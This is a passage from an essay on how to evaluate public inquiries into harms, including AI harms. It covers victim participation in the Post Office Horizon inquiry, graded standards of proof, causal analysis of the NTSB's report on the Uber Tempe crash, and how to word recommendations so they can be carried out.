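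Core participants in British inquiries have a weaker version of this right. They can have a lawyer and make opening and closing statements, and they usually see evidence in advance. They can suggest questions for the inquiry's barrister to ask, but need permission to question a witness themselves. Organisations facing criticism can have the same status, so the number of core participants is a poor measure of how well an inquiry has treated the people harmed.

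Sir Wyn Williams, the retired judge who chairs the Horizon inquiry, called the people harmed before any other witnesses. The first volume of his report (Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, 2025) records more than 200 witness statements about the effects on people's lives, and 74 of the people who gave them also spoke at hearings between February and May 2022. Everyone following the inquiry therefore heard about the imprisonment, bankruptcy and illness before executives began to explain their actions.

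The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Information sheet for media* (2025) reports that 298 witnesses gave evidence in person on 226 days. The inquiry also disclosed 274,604 documents to core participants. Few postmasters could have worked through that many documents without a lawyer, so evaluators need to ask about legal help as well as formal rights.

Some of the people worst affected could not testify. In March 2025, three months after the last hearing, the inquiry formally asked the Post Office about people who had taken their own lives. The company named six former postmasters and seven other people whose families blamed Horizon for their deaths. Sir Wyn thought there was a real possibility that Horizon had led to the deaths, but he did not have the medical evidence to decide. He had avoided exploring most of them at the hearings because the subject was so painful for the families. A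 count based only on witnesses would have missed most of these deaths.

The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry also used other methods to reach people who would never appear at a hearing. It opened a listening project, In Your Own Words, in March 2024, and that July its researchers began contacting up to 16,000 people about their experiences of the Post Office, according to the inquiry's *News*. However, giving an account to a researcher does not let anyone question the Post Office.

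### What an inquest jury adds

A jury brings members of the wider public into an inquest as decision-makers. In British Columbia, jurors can question witnesses and make recommendations. At the inquest into the Tumbler Ridge shooting, an engineer explaining why ChatGPT replied as it did would have to make sense to five to seven people with no special knowledge of AI, who could ask again if they did not understand.

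A jury can also give a disputed conclusion more credibility. At the second inquests into the Hillsborough football stadium disaster, jurors decided in 2016 that the victims were unlawfully killed and that supporters' behaviour had not contributed. Police had blamed supporters since 1989. The families had more reason to trust this conclusion from a jury than from officials, who had failed them for so long.

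However, the coroner, rather than the jury, decides which witnesses to call and what the inquest covers. The jury disbands after giving its verdict, so it cannot check whether anyone acts on its recommendations. Because Tumbler Ridge is a small town, local jurors would probably know some of the families, while jurors from further away would know less about the town's police and health services. A jury of five to seven people is also too small to represent public opinion.

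### Learning the results

Sierra Leone's truth commission made ambitious plans to publicise its findings. *Reports That Transform* (Varney, 2024) reproduces its timetable. Editors were to finish an illustrated children's version by early December 2003. Civil society groups were to read out highlights simultaneously in districts across the country on the day the president received the report in January 2004. The commission missed every deadline, and the president did not receive the report until October 2004.

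The children's version appeared in 2004, with help from UNICEF. It is less clear whether the simultaneous readings took place. An evaluator should give credit for the children's version but treat the readings as unconfirmed, since a commission short of time may easily drop events planned for its last day.

The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry published its first volume, of more than 80,000 words, in July 2025. The Post Office Project's *Inquiry Report 1* (2025) calls it "detailed, dry, and yet sometimes moving". For people unlikely to read so much, the inquiry produced a short plain-language summary, *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025), along with an accessible version and a Welsh translation of the recommendations. Sir Wyn also gave a public address. Core participants were entitled to see the report before publication.

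These are sensible formats, but their existence doesn't show that postmasters used them. An evaluator would need to ask a sample of claimants whether they had read any version and whether it helped them decide what to do about compensation.

The volume is unusual in putting the harm first. Sir Wyn included 17 individual stories and chose many people who were not already well known. He estimated that courts had convicted about 1,000 people in cases based on Horizon evidence, and found that another 50 to 60 or so had been prosecuted but not convicted. They still faced bad publicity and hostility from neighbours after being acquitted.

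Most of his 19 recommendations were about improving the compensation schemes. He asked for:

- free legal advice before claimants chose between a fixed sum and an individual assessment;
- a new scheme for close relatives who had themselves suffered seriously;
- a permanent public body to run future compensation schemes for people wronged by the state;
- a programme of restorative justice, in which organisations hear from the people they harmed and discuss how to make amends.

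In October 2025 the Department for Business and Trade's *Government response to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry report (volume 1)* accepted 17 recommendations and rejected one. It only "acknowledged" the proposal for a permanent body, and promised a fuller statement by summer 2026. These totals overstate the inquiry's effect. By the department's account, two of the accepted recommendations described what the compensation schemes already did. The department accepted the recommendation on legal advice only "broadly", because it thought lawyers could not help so many people before the main scheme closed. It offered to fund advice later for people who wanted to appeal against a fixed sum they had accepted. The rejected recommendation would have closed an older procedure for settling disputes, and the department argued, fairly convincingly, that postmasters should still be able to choose it.

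By 30 September 2026 the government had paid about £1.73 billion to more than 14,000 claimants, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. The restorative justice programme was running. Relatives could register for their scheme, but the department did not expect to begin processing claims until early 2027. People who thought they had accepted too small a fixed sum were due to get an independent review in November 2026, sixteen months after Sir Wyn asked ministers to consider the matter urgently. *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal* (Hyde, 2026) describes the claims process as slow and adversarial, and puts most of the blame on the Post Office.

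Not all of these payments resulted from the inquiry. Compensation schemes existed before it reported, and a television drama in January 2024 greatly increased the pressure on ministers. But postmasters' lawyers told Sir Wyn that his compensation hearings had helped persuade the government to improve the schemes. Their view is useful evidence, though they had asked for the hearings and had an interest in their success.

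Postmasters are still waiting for a full account of who knew about the faults and when. In *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, Williams (2026) said in July that five more volumes of his inquiry's report were some months away. He was still sending warning letters to people and organisations he intended to criticise, who have a legal right to respond. He decided to publish all five volumes together because four of them are too closely connected to read separately. They had not appeared by the end of November, and Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* (2026) warns that more victims are likely to die before they are published.

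Publishing the volume on harm early was a good decision because claimants could benefit from it immediately. It also means the people who testified first have so far received a careful description of their suffering but very little about who was responsible for it.

### Legal procedure and public spectacle

Formal procedure can discourage the people an inquiry most needs to hear from. Andrew Williams, the Warwick law professor who proposed a Council of Inquiries, argues that inquiries can seem legalistic and exclusionary to victims and witnesses, and wants them to borrow methods from social science.

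Ireton's history shows why the procedure is hard to remove. In 1966 a royal commission recommended safeguards, including lawyers and the chance to cross-examine witnesses, for people whose reputations an inquiry might damage. The same safeguards later gave survivors and bereaved families a formal role. They also made inquiries longer, more expensive and more like trials.

One possible answer is to use different procedures for different witnesses. The Hillsborough Independent Panel, which reported in 2012, could not compel evidence, yet Andrew Williams notes that many people thought it highly successful at uncovering the truth and treating the bereaved with respect. But the panel relied on organisations to hand over documents, which an AI company facing lawsuits might refuse to do. An inquiry could therefore compel evidence only from companies and agencies, and let the people harmed choose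 a hearing, a private interview or a written statement.

Hearings can also become entertainment. Live video of barristers questioning Post Office executives attracted a large audience, and Andrew Williams compares some recent sessions to show trials, without going so far as to call them that. Viewers may enjoy seeing a powerful person humiliated and learn little about how the harm happened. A barrister may be tempted to spend time on an embarrassing email when a dull question about software testing would reveal more.

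Public attention helps by making an inquiry harder for ministers to ignore. An evaluator can check whether the report's findings come mainly from the famous witnesses or from documents and less prominent people. Nobody can do this properly for Horizon until the remaining volumes appear.

### Distress and trauma-informed practice

Giving evidence can make people feel worse. A parent may have to describe a child's death in front of strangers, lawyers and cameras. A randomised experiment in Sierra Leone found that community reconciliation ceremonies increased forgiveness but harmed mental health. Those ceremonies were very different from a British public hearing, so the result does not predict how witnesses will be affected, but it is a reason for caution about the common assumption that speaking brings relief.

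Trauma-informed practice means organising an inquiry on the assumption that many participants have had a traumatic experience, and trying not to repeat the loss of control that came with it. In practical terms, an inquiry can:

- let witnesses choose how and where to give evidence, and bring someone with them;
- tell them the topics of the questions in advance, and agree on breaks;
- warn them before showing distressing material;
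- offer counselling before the hearing and for some time after it;
- contact them before the report comes out, so that they do not first hear its findings on the news.

At an inquiry into harm from an AI system, bereaved parents could hear a barrister read out distressing conversations, such as what their child told a chatbot or what a chatbot told their child's killer. The inquiry should ask them beforehand whether they want to be in the room.

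The Horizon inquiry offered participants wellbeing support and did not let the Post Office challenge the evidence on human impact, so witnesses did not have to argue again with the organisation that had accused them. Because the Post Office had not been able to challenge this evidence, Sir Wyn retold the witnesses' accounts of audits and interrogations but made no findings, at that stage, about exactly what had happened in each case.

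That was reasonable for a volume about the effects on people's lives. If a disputed fact depends on one person's memory, somebody has to test that memory, and the inquiry's own barrister can do so more gently than a lawyer for the company. Trauma-informed practice should change how an inquiry asks difficult questions without removing the ones it needs.

An evaluator should find out how many witnesses were offered support, how many used it and how they felt several months later. It is especially important to include people who withdrew before testifying, because a survey of only those who completed the process would miss anyone it had driven away.

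### Unmet expectations

Ireton argues that much of the disappointment with inquiries comes from misunderstanding their purpose. An inquiry with a judge, barristers and sworn witnesses looks like a court, so people expect it to deliver justice. But in law it is part of the political process and does not exist mainly to serve survivors or any other group.

Better information would remove only some of the disappointment, because people also want incompatible things. Survivors often ask for a comprehensive inquiry, while ministers and taxpayers want a quick and cheap one. Survivors also disagree with one another. These conflicts have led some participants to boycott, or threaten to boycott, inquiries including those into Grenfell, infected blood and child sexual abuse.

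Ireton's remedy is for ministers, inquiry staff and lawyers to explain from the start what an inquiry can and cannot do. This would help, but people may find even an honest explanation hard to accept when every other route has failed. Ireton recognises this, and suggests that people ask for inquiries partly because courts and regulators have not given them what they need. Many postmasters want prosecutions, which Sir Wyn cannot bring. Rowe reports in *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe* that police said in their latest update that they were focusing on 15 suspects and would set out a timetable only after Sir Wyn's final report.

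Andrew Williams, by contrast, wants inquiries to make protecting and supporting those harmed a priority. He also points out that little is known about whether they succeed. He finds hardly any research testing the claim, often made by governments and parliamentary committees, that inquiries let victims be heard and give them catharsis. The claim that inquiries usually disappoint people is also poorly supported, because it relies heavily on complaints and legal challenges, which satisfied participants rarely make.

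An inquiry could help settle the question by asking participants at the start what they hope for, then asking them again after the report and a year or two later. This would separate hopes that no inquiry could meet, such as a prison sentence, from those the inquiry could have met but did not, such as a returned phone call.

### People who do not know that a system harmed them

All of these methods assume that people know they have something to say. Postmasters at least knew that the Post Office was demanding money from them, yet many came forward very late. In mid-2025, more than 25 years after Horizon's introduction, Sir Wyn expected the number of eligible claimants, then 10,000, to rise by hundreds or perhaps more. About fifteen months later, the government had already paid more than 14,000 claimants.

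Someone whom a ranking system wrongly rejected for a job may have no sign that this happened, and so will not answer a public call for evidence about ranking systems. Those who do answer will tend to work in technology, belong to a union or have a lawyer, and their experience may be quite different. Even when the harm is obvious, AI's role in it may not be, as was the case after the Tumbler Ridge shooting until the press reported on the shooter's ChatGPT account.

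An inquiry therefore has to look for these people instead of waiting for them to come forward. It can order the operator to list everyone the system assessed, then invite a random sample of them to give evidence. The sample would include people who had never thought of complaining, and would show how common each kind of harm was. The inquiry should pay them for their time and send the invitations itself, since people may mistake a letter from the company that rejected them for a fraud or throw it away unread.

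Contacting people has risks. A letter about a system that flags suspected fraud or mental illness could reveal the suspicion to anyone else who opens it. Many people would first learn of the harm from the letter, so it should explain how to challenge the decision and where to get help. If the operator has deleted its records, the inquiry may have to contact people through unions, advice centres and patients' groups, which reach only some of those affected.

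An inquiry usually consults on its mandate before it has examined any records, when most of the people harmed by a hidden system cannot yet take part. It should consult again once it has found them, while there is still time to add questions. An evaluator can check whether the inquiry closed its list of issues before it first contacted people who had not known about the system. If it did, those people had no say in what the inquiry investigated.

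## Quality of the report: findings, causes and clarity

Most people know an inquiry only through its report. They did not attend the hearings and cannot read the confidential documents, so the report has to show them what evidence supports its conclusions, how certain those conclusions are and why the harm happened. An evaluator can check whether it does as soon as the report is published, before anyone has acted on it.

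The most detailed practical guidance comes from truth commissions, which have to draw general conclusions from thousands of personal accounts. Varney wrote a guide to report writing for the International Center for Transitional Justice, a human rights organisation. Its examples of failure are as useful as its advice, but it draws on practitioners' experience, not on tests of which methods produce the most accurate reports.

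### From statements to findings

South Africa's commission took more than 20,000 statements in two years. Each mentioned two or three victims on average, so the commission had over 50,000 cases to check. Staff entered every alleged violation in a database as a separate act so they could count what each victim had suffered and which organisations were involved. Investigators compared the basic facts with court files, death certificates, medical records and newspapers. A committee then made a "pre-finding", in which it could accept a statement as true on the balance of probabilities, reject it or send it back for more work. If an accepted statement implicated a named person, the commission wrote to that person and invited a reply. A national group reviewed samples from each region to make sure that every region applied the same standard.

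An inquiry into an automated benefits system could similarly record each wrong decision as a separate entry. One claimant may have received several wrong decisions with different causes, and these differences could be missed if the file were organised by claimant.

Some true accounts have no documents to support them. Chile's Valech Commission, which investigated political imprisonment and torture, had no corroborating documents for about 40% of the cases it accepted. It compared each account with others from the same place and period, and consulted people who had worked there at the time. An inquiry could use this method for people who have lost an agency's letter, if the agency's computer made the same error in similar cases that month. The method can show that an account is plausible, but a false account may also fit the pattern.

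A report should state how many of its cases the inquiry checked. Tunisia's commission received about 60,000 complaints and investigated and corroborated 174, or 0.3%. Commissions often examine a few "window cases" in depth because these illustrate many others, which is reasonable if the report explains the choice. For an automated system with complete records, a random sample would be better, since investigators tend to remember the most shocking cases.

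Varney recommends that researchers defend their draft findings before the commissioners in a series of workshops. The published report should give the facts, analysis and sources behind each finding, or say that a source is confidential. He warns that findings without a stated basis tend to discredit all the others.

### Stating how certain a finding is

A Geneva Academy study, which Varney summarises, divides the standards of proof that inquiries use into four levels. The top three closely match the grades that El Salvador's truth commission used in its 1993 report.

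| Standard | Evidence needed | Typical wording | El Salvador's grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | Grounds for suspicion, though other conclusions are possible | "It may be reasonable to conclude" | None; the commission made no finding |
| Balance of probabilities | More evidence for the finding than against it | "It is reasonable to conclude" | Sufficient |
| Clear and convincing | Very solid support and little to the contrary | "It is clear" | Substantial |
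| Overwhelming | Conclusive or highly convincing evidence | "It is overwhelmingly clear" | Full |

El Salvador's commission investigated more than thirty cases in depth and gave its degree of certainty for each. According to Fernández Torné, the commission used the same degrees of certainty to decide whether it had enough evidence to name someone as a perpetrator.

Most inquiries apply the balance of probabilities throughout. This is simpler than grading findings by the strength of their evidence, but readers can't tell a finding that is barely more likely than not from one that nobody could seriously dispute. Grades would be especially useful for AI harms because the quality of the evidence varies so much. An inquiry might have full evidence, from the logs, of what a chatbot wrote, substantial evidence that a manager had read a warning about it, and only sufficient evidence that a particular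 update caused the behaviour.

Grades also help with conclusions that depend on several findings. Suppose an inquiry thinks each of three findings is 70% likely: a manager read a warning, the manager could then have withdrawn the system in time, and withdrawal would have prevented a death. Each finding meets the balance of probabilities. But if the three are independent, the chance that all of them are true is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, so the inquiry should not conclude that the manager could have prevented the death. A report should grade its overall conclusion as well as the findings that support it.

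### Dissent, editing and structure

The commissioners who heard the evidence don't always control the final wording. After Kenya's truth commission approved its report, the president's office obtained an advance copy and pressed for changes to the chapter on land, which implicated members of the president's family. Most of the commissioners gave in. The three international members refused and wrote a dissent, which the majority would not publish with the report. In Sierra Leone, someone altered findings under the guise of copy-editing after the commissioners had approved them. The printers stopped while staff checked the whole text, which delayed publication by several months.

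An evaluator should find out who could change the text after approval and whether the report includes any dissent. Readers can see from a published dissent which findings were open to dispute. An inquiry whose chair is the only member cannot have a dissent, but the chair can still set out the best alternative explanation and explain why they rejected it.

Varney advises against giving every type of violation its own chapter, because the same events then appear repeatedly. He prefers a chronological account followed by the main themes, with one chapter that collects the findings and puts the most important first. Sierra Leone's commission made more than 500 findings but marked only 26 as primary. Peru's report ran to almost 8,000 pages, which very few people would read, so its commission also distributed an estimated 600,000 copies of a short version. Argentina's report was 463 pages long,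 was written in an accessible style, and became a bestseller.

A report on an AI system has to explain the system in terms a bereaved parent can understand and give engineers enough detail to check the explanation. It usually needs a plain account in the main text and a technical appendix. The evaluator should compare the two, because a tentative finding can easily sound definite once it is simplified.

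### Finding causes

*Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) divides an accident investigation into three questions: what happened, why it happened, and what would prevent it from happening again. Investigators often answer the second question with the "Swiss cheese" model, in which a system's safety depends on several layers of defence, such as alarms, training, management and regulation. Every layer has weaknesses, like the holes in a slice of cheese, and an accident happens when the holes line up. The last technical fault is only one of these holes. If an inquiry identifies that fault but not the management decisions that allowed it, the company may repair the fault and then produce another.

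The usual test for a cause is to imagine the same events without one factor and ask whether the harm would still have happened. If not, the factor was a cause. One well-known problem with this test is that it counts too many factors as causes. For example, a crash would also not have happened if the victim had stayed at home. Investigators therefore concentrate on factors that somebody could reasonably have been expected to control.

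The test can also miss real causes. Suppose a program wrongly marks a claimant as a fraud, and on the same day a clerk types in the wrong income. Either error alone would have stopped the payments, so the test counts neither as a cause, although together they fully explain the harm. An inquiry should therefore consider what would have happened if neither error had occurred.

The causes that investigators find also depend on their assumptions about how accidents happen, known as their accident model. In 2009 the safety researchers Jonas Lundberg, Carl Rollenhagen and Erik Hollnagel examined eight manuals for accident investigators and concluded that the causes an investigation finds reflect its accident model, a principle they called "what you look for is what you find". They didn't compare how different teams investigated the same accident, so their work doesn't measure how strong the effect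 is.

Reporting forms for AI incidents could easily have this effect. Sidhu and colleagues note that the European Commission's template has reporters state what went wrong "with the system" and the likely cause, leaving definitive root causes to the final report. A company could answer truthfully without mentioning that its managers had cancelled a safety test. The OECD's framework separates direct causes from contributing factors and lists possibilities such as human error and overreliance on the system. This should prompt fuller answers, though reporters may simply choose from the list.

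Hindsight bias is another danger. Experiments by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff in the 1970s found that people who know an event's outcome overestimate how predictable it was. Anyone who reads a killer's conversations with a chatbot after the killings will probably find the warning signs obvious. An inquiry can test this by asking experienced reviewers which of a mixture of flagged conversations they would have reported to the police, without telling them which users later became violent. If they report the killer's conversation but few of the others, the criticism of the company for not reporting it is much stronger. If they report nearly all of them or miss the killer's, the signs were less clear than they now seem. In a famous case, the inquiry would have to disguise the details so that reviewers did not recognise it.

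### The Tempe report

The investigation into an Uber test car's crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 shows how much a thorough technical inquiry can establish. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself with an operator in the driver's seat when it struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software did.

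| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | How the software classified Herzberg | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Judged that she was not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Treated her as stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Treated her as stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Predicted that she would move along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternately | Switched between the two predictions |
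| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Treated her as stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Predicted that she would move along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Recognised an emergency and suppressed braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and started a plan to slow down gradually |

The sensors detected her more than five seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The software discarded its record of her earlier movements each time the classification changed, so it did not predict that she would walk into the car's path. The car slowed a little, but only because it was approaching a right turn.

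Uber added the one-second delay deliberately because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The software waited while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber had designed it to brake hard after the delay only if that could still prevent a collision, not just to make an impact less severe. By then it was too late to prevent this one. The preliminary report had said that Uber had disabled emergency braking while the computer was driving. The final report's account is more precise and more useful to other developers, who might have made a similar choice for similar reasons.

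The operator was the main safeguard in an emergency. Video from inside the car showed her looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and up about one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg, and braked only afterwards. She told investigators that her own phone had been in her purse and that she had been attending to the car's tablet computer. However, phone records showed that her phone was streaming a television show, and the tablet's data showed that she had not touched it for about 19 minutes. The investigators could test her account only because they had several independent records.

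The NTSB then examined the company. Uber could review video of its operators but rarely did. It had never reprimanded this operator and had given her an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. Less than five months before the crash, it had cut the operators in each car from two to one, while its competitor Cruise still used two, according to Fortune (2019). The unit running the tests had no separate safety division or formal safety plan. Regulators had also done little. Arizona did not review safety plans before it let companies test, and the federal road safety agency only invited companies to submit safety assessments.

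Uber's software also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking whenever the software was driving. Volvo simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. With Volvo's braking system on, the car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. This counterfactual test gives numbers, but Volvo ran it and had an interest in the result, and the simulation assumed perfect sensors and a steady walk in a straight line. Uber and Volvo had also considered the two systems incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's system available during automated driving, which shows that the problem could be solved. Fortune reported that Uber also said its new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact, but this was the company's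 claim about its own product.

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It found that Uber contributed to the crash through poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to guard against automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. It attributed all three failures to Uber's inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight.

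The evidence supports this list, but the order is debatable. The operator's distraction passes the counterfactual test, since the NTSB found that she would probably have had time to react if she had been paying attention. The decision to disable Volvo's braking seems to pass it too. Calling one of them the probable cause and the other a contributing factor is partly a convention, and it led to headlines about a driver with a phone. Winfield and colleagues mention research on "moral crumple zones", in which a human operator takes the blame for failures that were only partly within their control. The report avoids this in its body, where it explains how Uber made distraction likely, but not in its one-sentence conclusion.

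The report's wording is also more certain than its evidence in two places. One finding is that Herzberg's behaviour was "possibly" due to the effects of drugs, which blood tests had detected, but the statement of probable cause calls her "the impaired pedestrian". Another finding rules out drugs or alcohol as a factor in the operator's driving, although nobody tested the operator. A police officer trained to recognise drug use had examined her at the scene and found no grounds for a test. On El Salvador's scale, that might count as sufficient evidence but hardly as full evidence. Neither point changes the main conclusions, but the first was unfair to Herzberg, who had died and could not reply.

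### Naming people or avoiding blame

Fernández Torné's ninth criterion gives a truth commission credit for naming individual perpetrators. By law and regulation, the NTSB does not assign fault, and courts may not use its reports as evidence in civil claims for damages. Its Tempe report identifies the operator by age and role rather than by name, so it would fail the criterion even though it is much more informative than most reports that name people.

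The case for naming individuals is that it holds them to account, vindicates victims whom the authorities have ignored and makes the historical record more accurate. Without names, a report may describe decisions without showing who made them. In a large company, attributing decisions to "the organisation" can protect the few executives who had the power to act.

The main argument against naming individuals is that it discourages candour, which is why aviation keeps safety investigations separate from discipline and legal claims, as Winfield and colleagues explain. Naming can also be unfair, because an inquiry can rarely name everyone responsible and may name the people whose emails happened to survive. Varney adds that a proper process takes time and money, because the commission has to hear people's replies and investigate any credible new evidence in them.

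Liberia's commission published a list of the "worst known perpetrators" and recommended prosecuting them and barring them from office, but it gave no evidence against them and did not mention most of them elsewhere in the report. In 2011 Liberia's Supreme Court found that the commission had violated the rights of people it implicated by not showing them the evidence or letting them respond.

A promise not to assign blame does not guarantee candour. The Tempe operator gave a no-blame investigator a wrong account about her phone. The police were also investigating her, and prosecutors later charged her, so she had good reason to be careful about what she said. A safety investigator's promise covers only its own report, not what police or prosecutors do. This is a single case, and engineers who face no criminal charge may well be more open.

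The two approaches can coexist if different bodies carry them out. A safety investigation should name organisations, as the NTSB did with Uber, and describe individuals by role. An inquiry into responsibility should name senior people if it has at least substantial evidence that they knew of a danger and could have acted, and has addressed their replies. Varney would also accept a finding against leaders who controlled the people responsible and did not try to stop them. Junior staff, such as a reviewer who followed the company's rules on when to call the police, rarely need to be named. An evaluator should judge each report by the approach that suited its purpose, then check whether anyone carried out the other kind of investigation.

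### Asking the wrong question

A report can answer its question correctly and still miss the main lesson. *Public inquiries into conflict and security* (Thomas, Tudor and Pennell, 2024) argues that governments set up inquiries in response to scandals, which encourages a narrow focus on one event and the people directly involved. Judges reinforce this focus because they are used to asking what a particular person did, knew and intended. Judges or retired judges chaired 53 of the 76 British inquiries between 1990 and 2022.

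Thomas and colleagues' main example is the second inquiry into Bloody Sunday, which reported in 2010. It found that none of the people soldiers shot had posed a threat, overturning the conclusion of a hurried inquiry in 1972. They accept that this was a great achievement, but say the inquiry treated the killings largely as a failure on the day and gave little weight to disagreements among senior politicians and officers over whether to use restraint or repression. Those disagreements may help explain why commanders sent a unit with a reputation for excessive force.

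The inquiry into the death of Baha Mousa, an Iraqi civilian, in British army custody in 2003 went further back. It devoted separate parts of its work to how interrogation techniques banned in 1972 had returned to army training. However, it declined to blame any individual for the ban disappearing from army doctrine. Asking a wider question can therefore help an inquiry explain a harm better but leave individuals less accountable for it.

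An inquiry into a death involving a chatbot might examine only why a safety filter failed. It could also examine why the company released the product with that filter, who benefited from the early release and how often the filter had failed without anyone dying. Inquiries usually examine only cases that ended in harm, so the last of these is easy to neglect. But if investigators don't compare the fatal conversation with similar ones that ended safely, they may blame the death on a feature that the safe conversations also had.

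Broader questions take longer to answer, and claims about a company's culture are harder to test than claims about a line of code. Thomas and colleagues suggest accepting some evidence that would not survive cross-examination when the aim is to understand a system rather than to blame a person. That seems reasonable if the report grades such findings honestly. An evaluator can guard against the inquiry's framing by listing the plausible causes before reading the report, then checking which ones the inquiry considered.

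### Scoring a report

The rubric below combines these tests. A reviewer gives each item two points if the report meets the description, one if it partly does and none if it does not.

| Item | What earns two points |
|---|---|
| Evidence | Every main finding has sources and reasons, and the report says how many cases the inquiry checked |
| Certainty | The report grades its findings, and the summary is no more confident than the evidence |
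| Events | A clear timeline separates records from recollections and explains contradictions |
| Causes | The report goes beyond the last fault to design, management and regulation, and tests each cause |
| Hindsight | It judges decisions by what people knew or should have known at the time |
| Scope | It considers the plausible causes and explains which ones it left out |
| Fairness | People and organisations that it criticises had a chance to reply, and it deals with what they said |
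| Control of the text | It includes any dissent, and nobody outside the inquiry changed the findings |
| Clarity | A newcomer can find and understand the main findings, and an expert can check them |

A high total score should not make up for a serious failure. A report that gives no evidence for its findings is a bad report even if it is clear and fair, so a zero for evidence should be enough to fail it.

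At least two people should score the report independently, because these judgments are partly subjective. They should also check a sample of individual findings. Suppose two reviewers read the same 20 findings, and each decides that 15 are well supported. They agree that 13 are well supported and that 3 are not, and disagree about the other 4. Their raw agreement is 16 out of 20, or 80%.

That sounds impressive, but two people who approve most findings will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

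*κ* = (*p<sub>o</sub>* − *p<sub>e</sub>*) / (1 − *p<sub>e</sub>*)

Here *p<sub>o</sub>* is the observed agreement and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the agreement expected by chance. If each reviewer approved 75% of the findings at random, both would approve the same finding 0.75 × 0.75 = 56.25% of the time and both would reject it 0.25 × 0.25 = 6.25% of the time. Expected agreement is therefore 62.5%, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625), or about 0.47. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, so the reviewers achieved just under half of the possible improvement over chance.

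Kappa depends on how many findings the reviewers approve. If each had approved 18 of the 20 and they had still agreed on 16, they would have disagreed about every finding that either doubted, and kappa would be about −0.11, slightly worse than chance. With only 20 findings, kappa is also imprecise. For the first example, a rough 95% confidence interval runs from 0 to 0.9.

The reviewers should publish their separate scores along with kappa, then discuss the disputed findings. Some disagreements will come from a missed footnote and be easy to settle. Others will come from an ambiguous finding, which is a fault in the report. For an AI inquiry, one reviewer should understand the technology and the other should know how to weigh testimony, because two engineers might agree perfectly and still overlook the same unfairness.

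## Recommendations and whether they are carried out

An inquiry can be right about what went wrong and still recommend things that nobody could carry out or check. Recommendations are normally only advice. Varney explains that a commission with the power to force a legislature, a government or a court to act would breach the separation of powers that most countries respect. Liberia passed a law requiring its government to carry out everything its truth commission recommended, and the Supreme Court struck the requirement down. An inquiry therefore depends on how well it words its recommendations and who presses for them afterwards.

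### What a good recommendation contains

According to Varney's guidance, a recommendation should respond to a particular finding, name the officeholder or organisation that has to act, and explain how the action would solve the problem. It should also be specific enough to follow, set a date, and be feasible with the money and skills available, although a commission should not hold back a proposal just because a government would dislike it. Beyond Varney's tests, it also helps if a recommendation says what evidence would show an outsider that the work is finished.

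Suppose an inquiry finds that a chatbot company banned a user for planning violence, and that nobody had to record why the company did not call the police. The recommendation "AI companies should work more closely with the police" would fail nearly all of these tests. A better one would be: "By 30 June 2027, the company's chief executive should ensure that a trained reviewer decides within 24 hours whether to report each account banned for planning violence, and records the reasons. The regulator should confirm this by examining 100 such accounts chosen at random." This could still be a bad idea, for instance if reviewers protected themselves by reporting everyone, but people could find that out because they would know what the company was supposed to do.

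Evaluators need to check what a recommendation's deadline applies to. The Thirlwall Inquiry, which followed the conviction of the nurse Lucy Letby for murdering babies at an English hospital, published its final report in September 2026. The case did not involve AI, but the recommendations in the inquiry's *Chapter 45* are unusually precise. One is for live cameras on every cot in neonatal units. Its deadline of 31 March 2027 is only for NHS England, which runs the health service in England, to publish a plan, so NHS England could meet it without installing any cameras. Under another, neonatal units have until the same date to meet national standards for storing insulin and controlling access to it, which an inspector could check by visiting the storeroom.

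Long lists of recommendations are another problem. El Salvador's truth commission took 15 pages to set out its recommendations, and Peru's took nearly 200. Sierra Leone's commission sorted its recommendations into groups. Those labelled "imperative" were to be carried out at once and monitored closely. The government had a reasonable time to work towards those that needed preparation, and only had to consider the rest seriously. Anyone checking progress could then see that delaying an imperative recommendation was worse than delaying one in the last group.

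### Strong and weak actions

A recommendation can pass all these tests and still do little good. Specialists in patient safety rank corrective actions by how much they depend on people remembering to do the right thing. The US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs a large hospital system, developed a widely used ranking with three levels. The AI examples below are not part of the original ranking.

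| Strength | In a hospital | With an AI or automated system |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger: makes the error difficult or impossible | Connectors that fit only the right tube; one standard type of pump | A benefits program that cannot send a debt notice without payslips to support it; an agent with no permission to cancel prescriptions |
| Intermediate: helps people notice or avoid the error | Checklists; more staff; software alerts | A second operator in a test car; an alarm when the driver looks away |
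| Weaker: relies on memory and attention | Training; new policies; warning labels | Telling staff to check the output; a notice that a chatbot can make mistakes |

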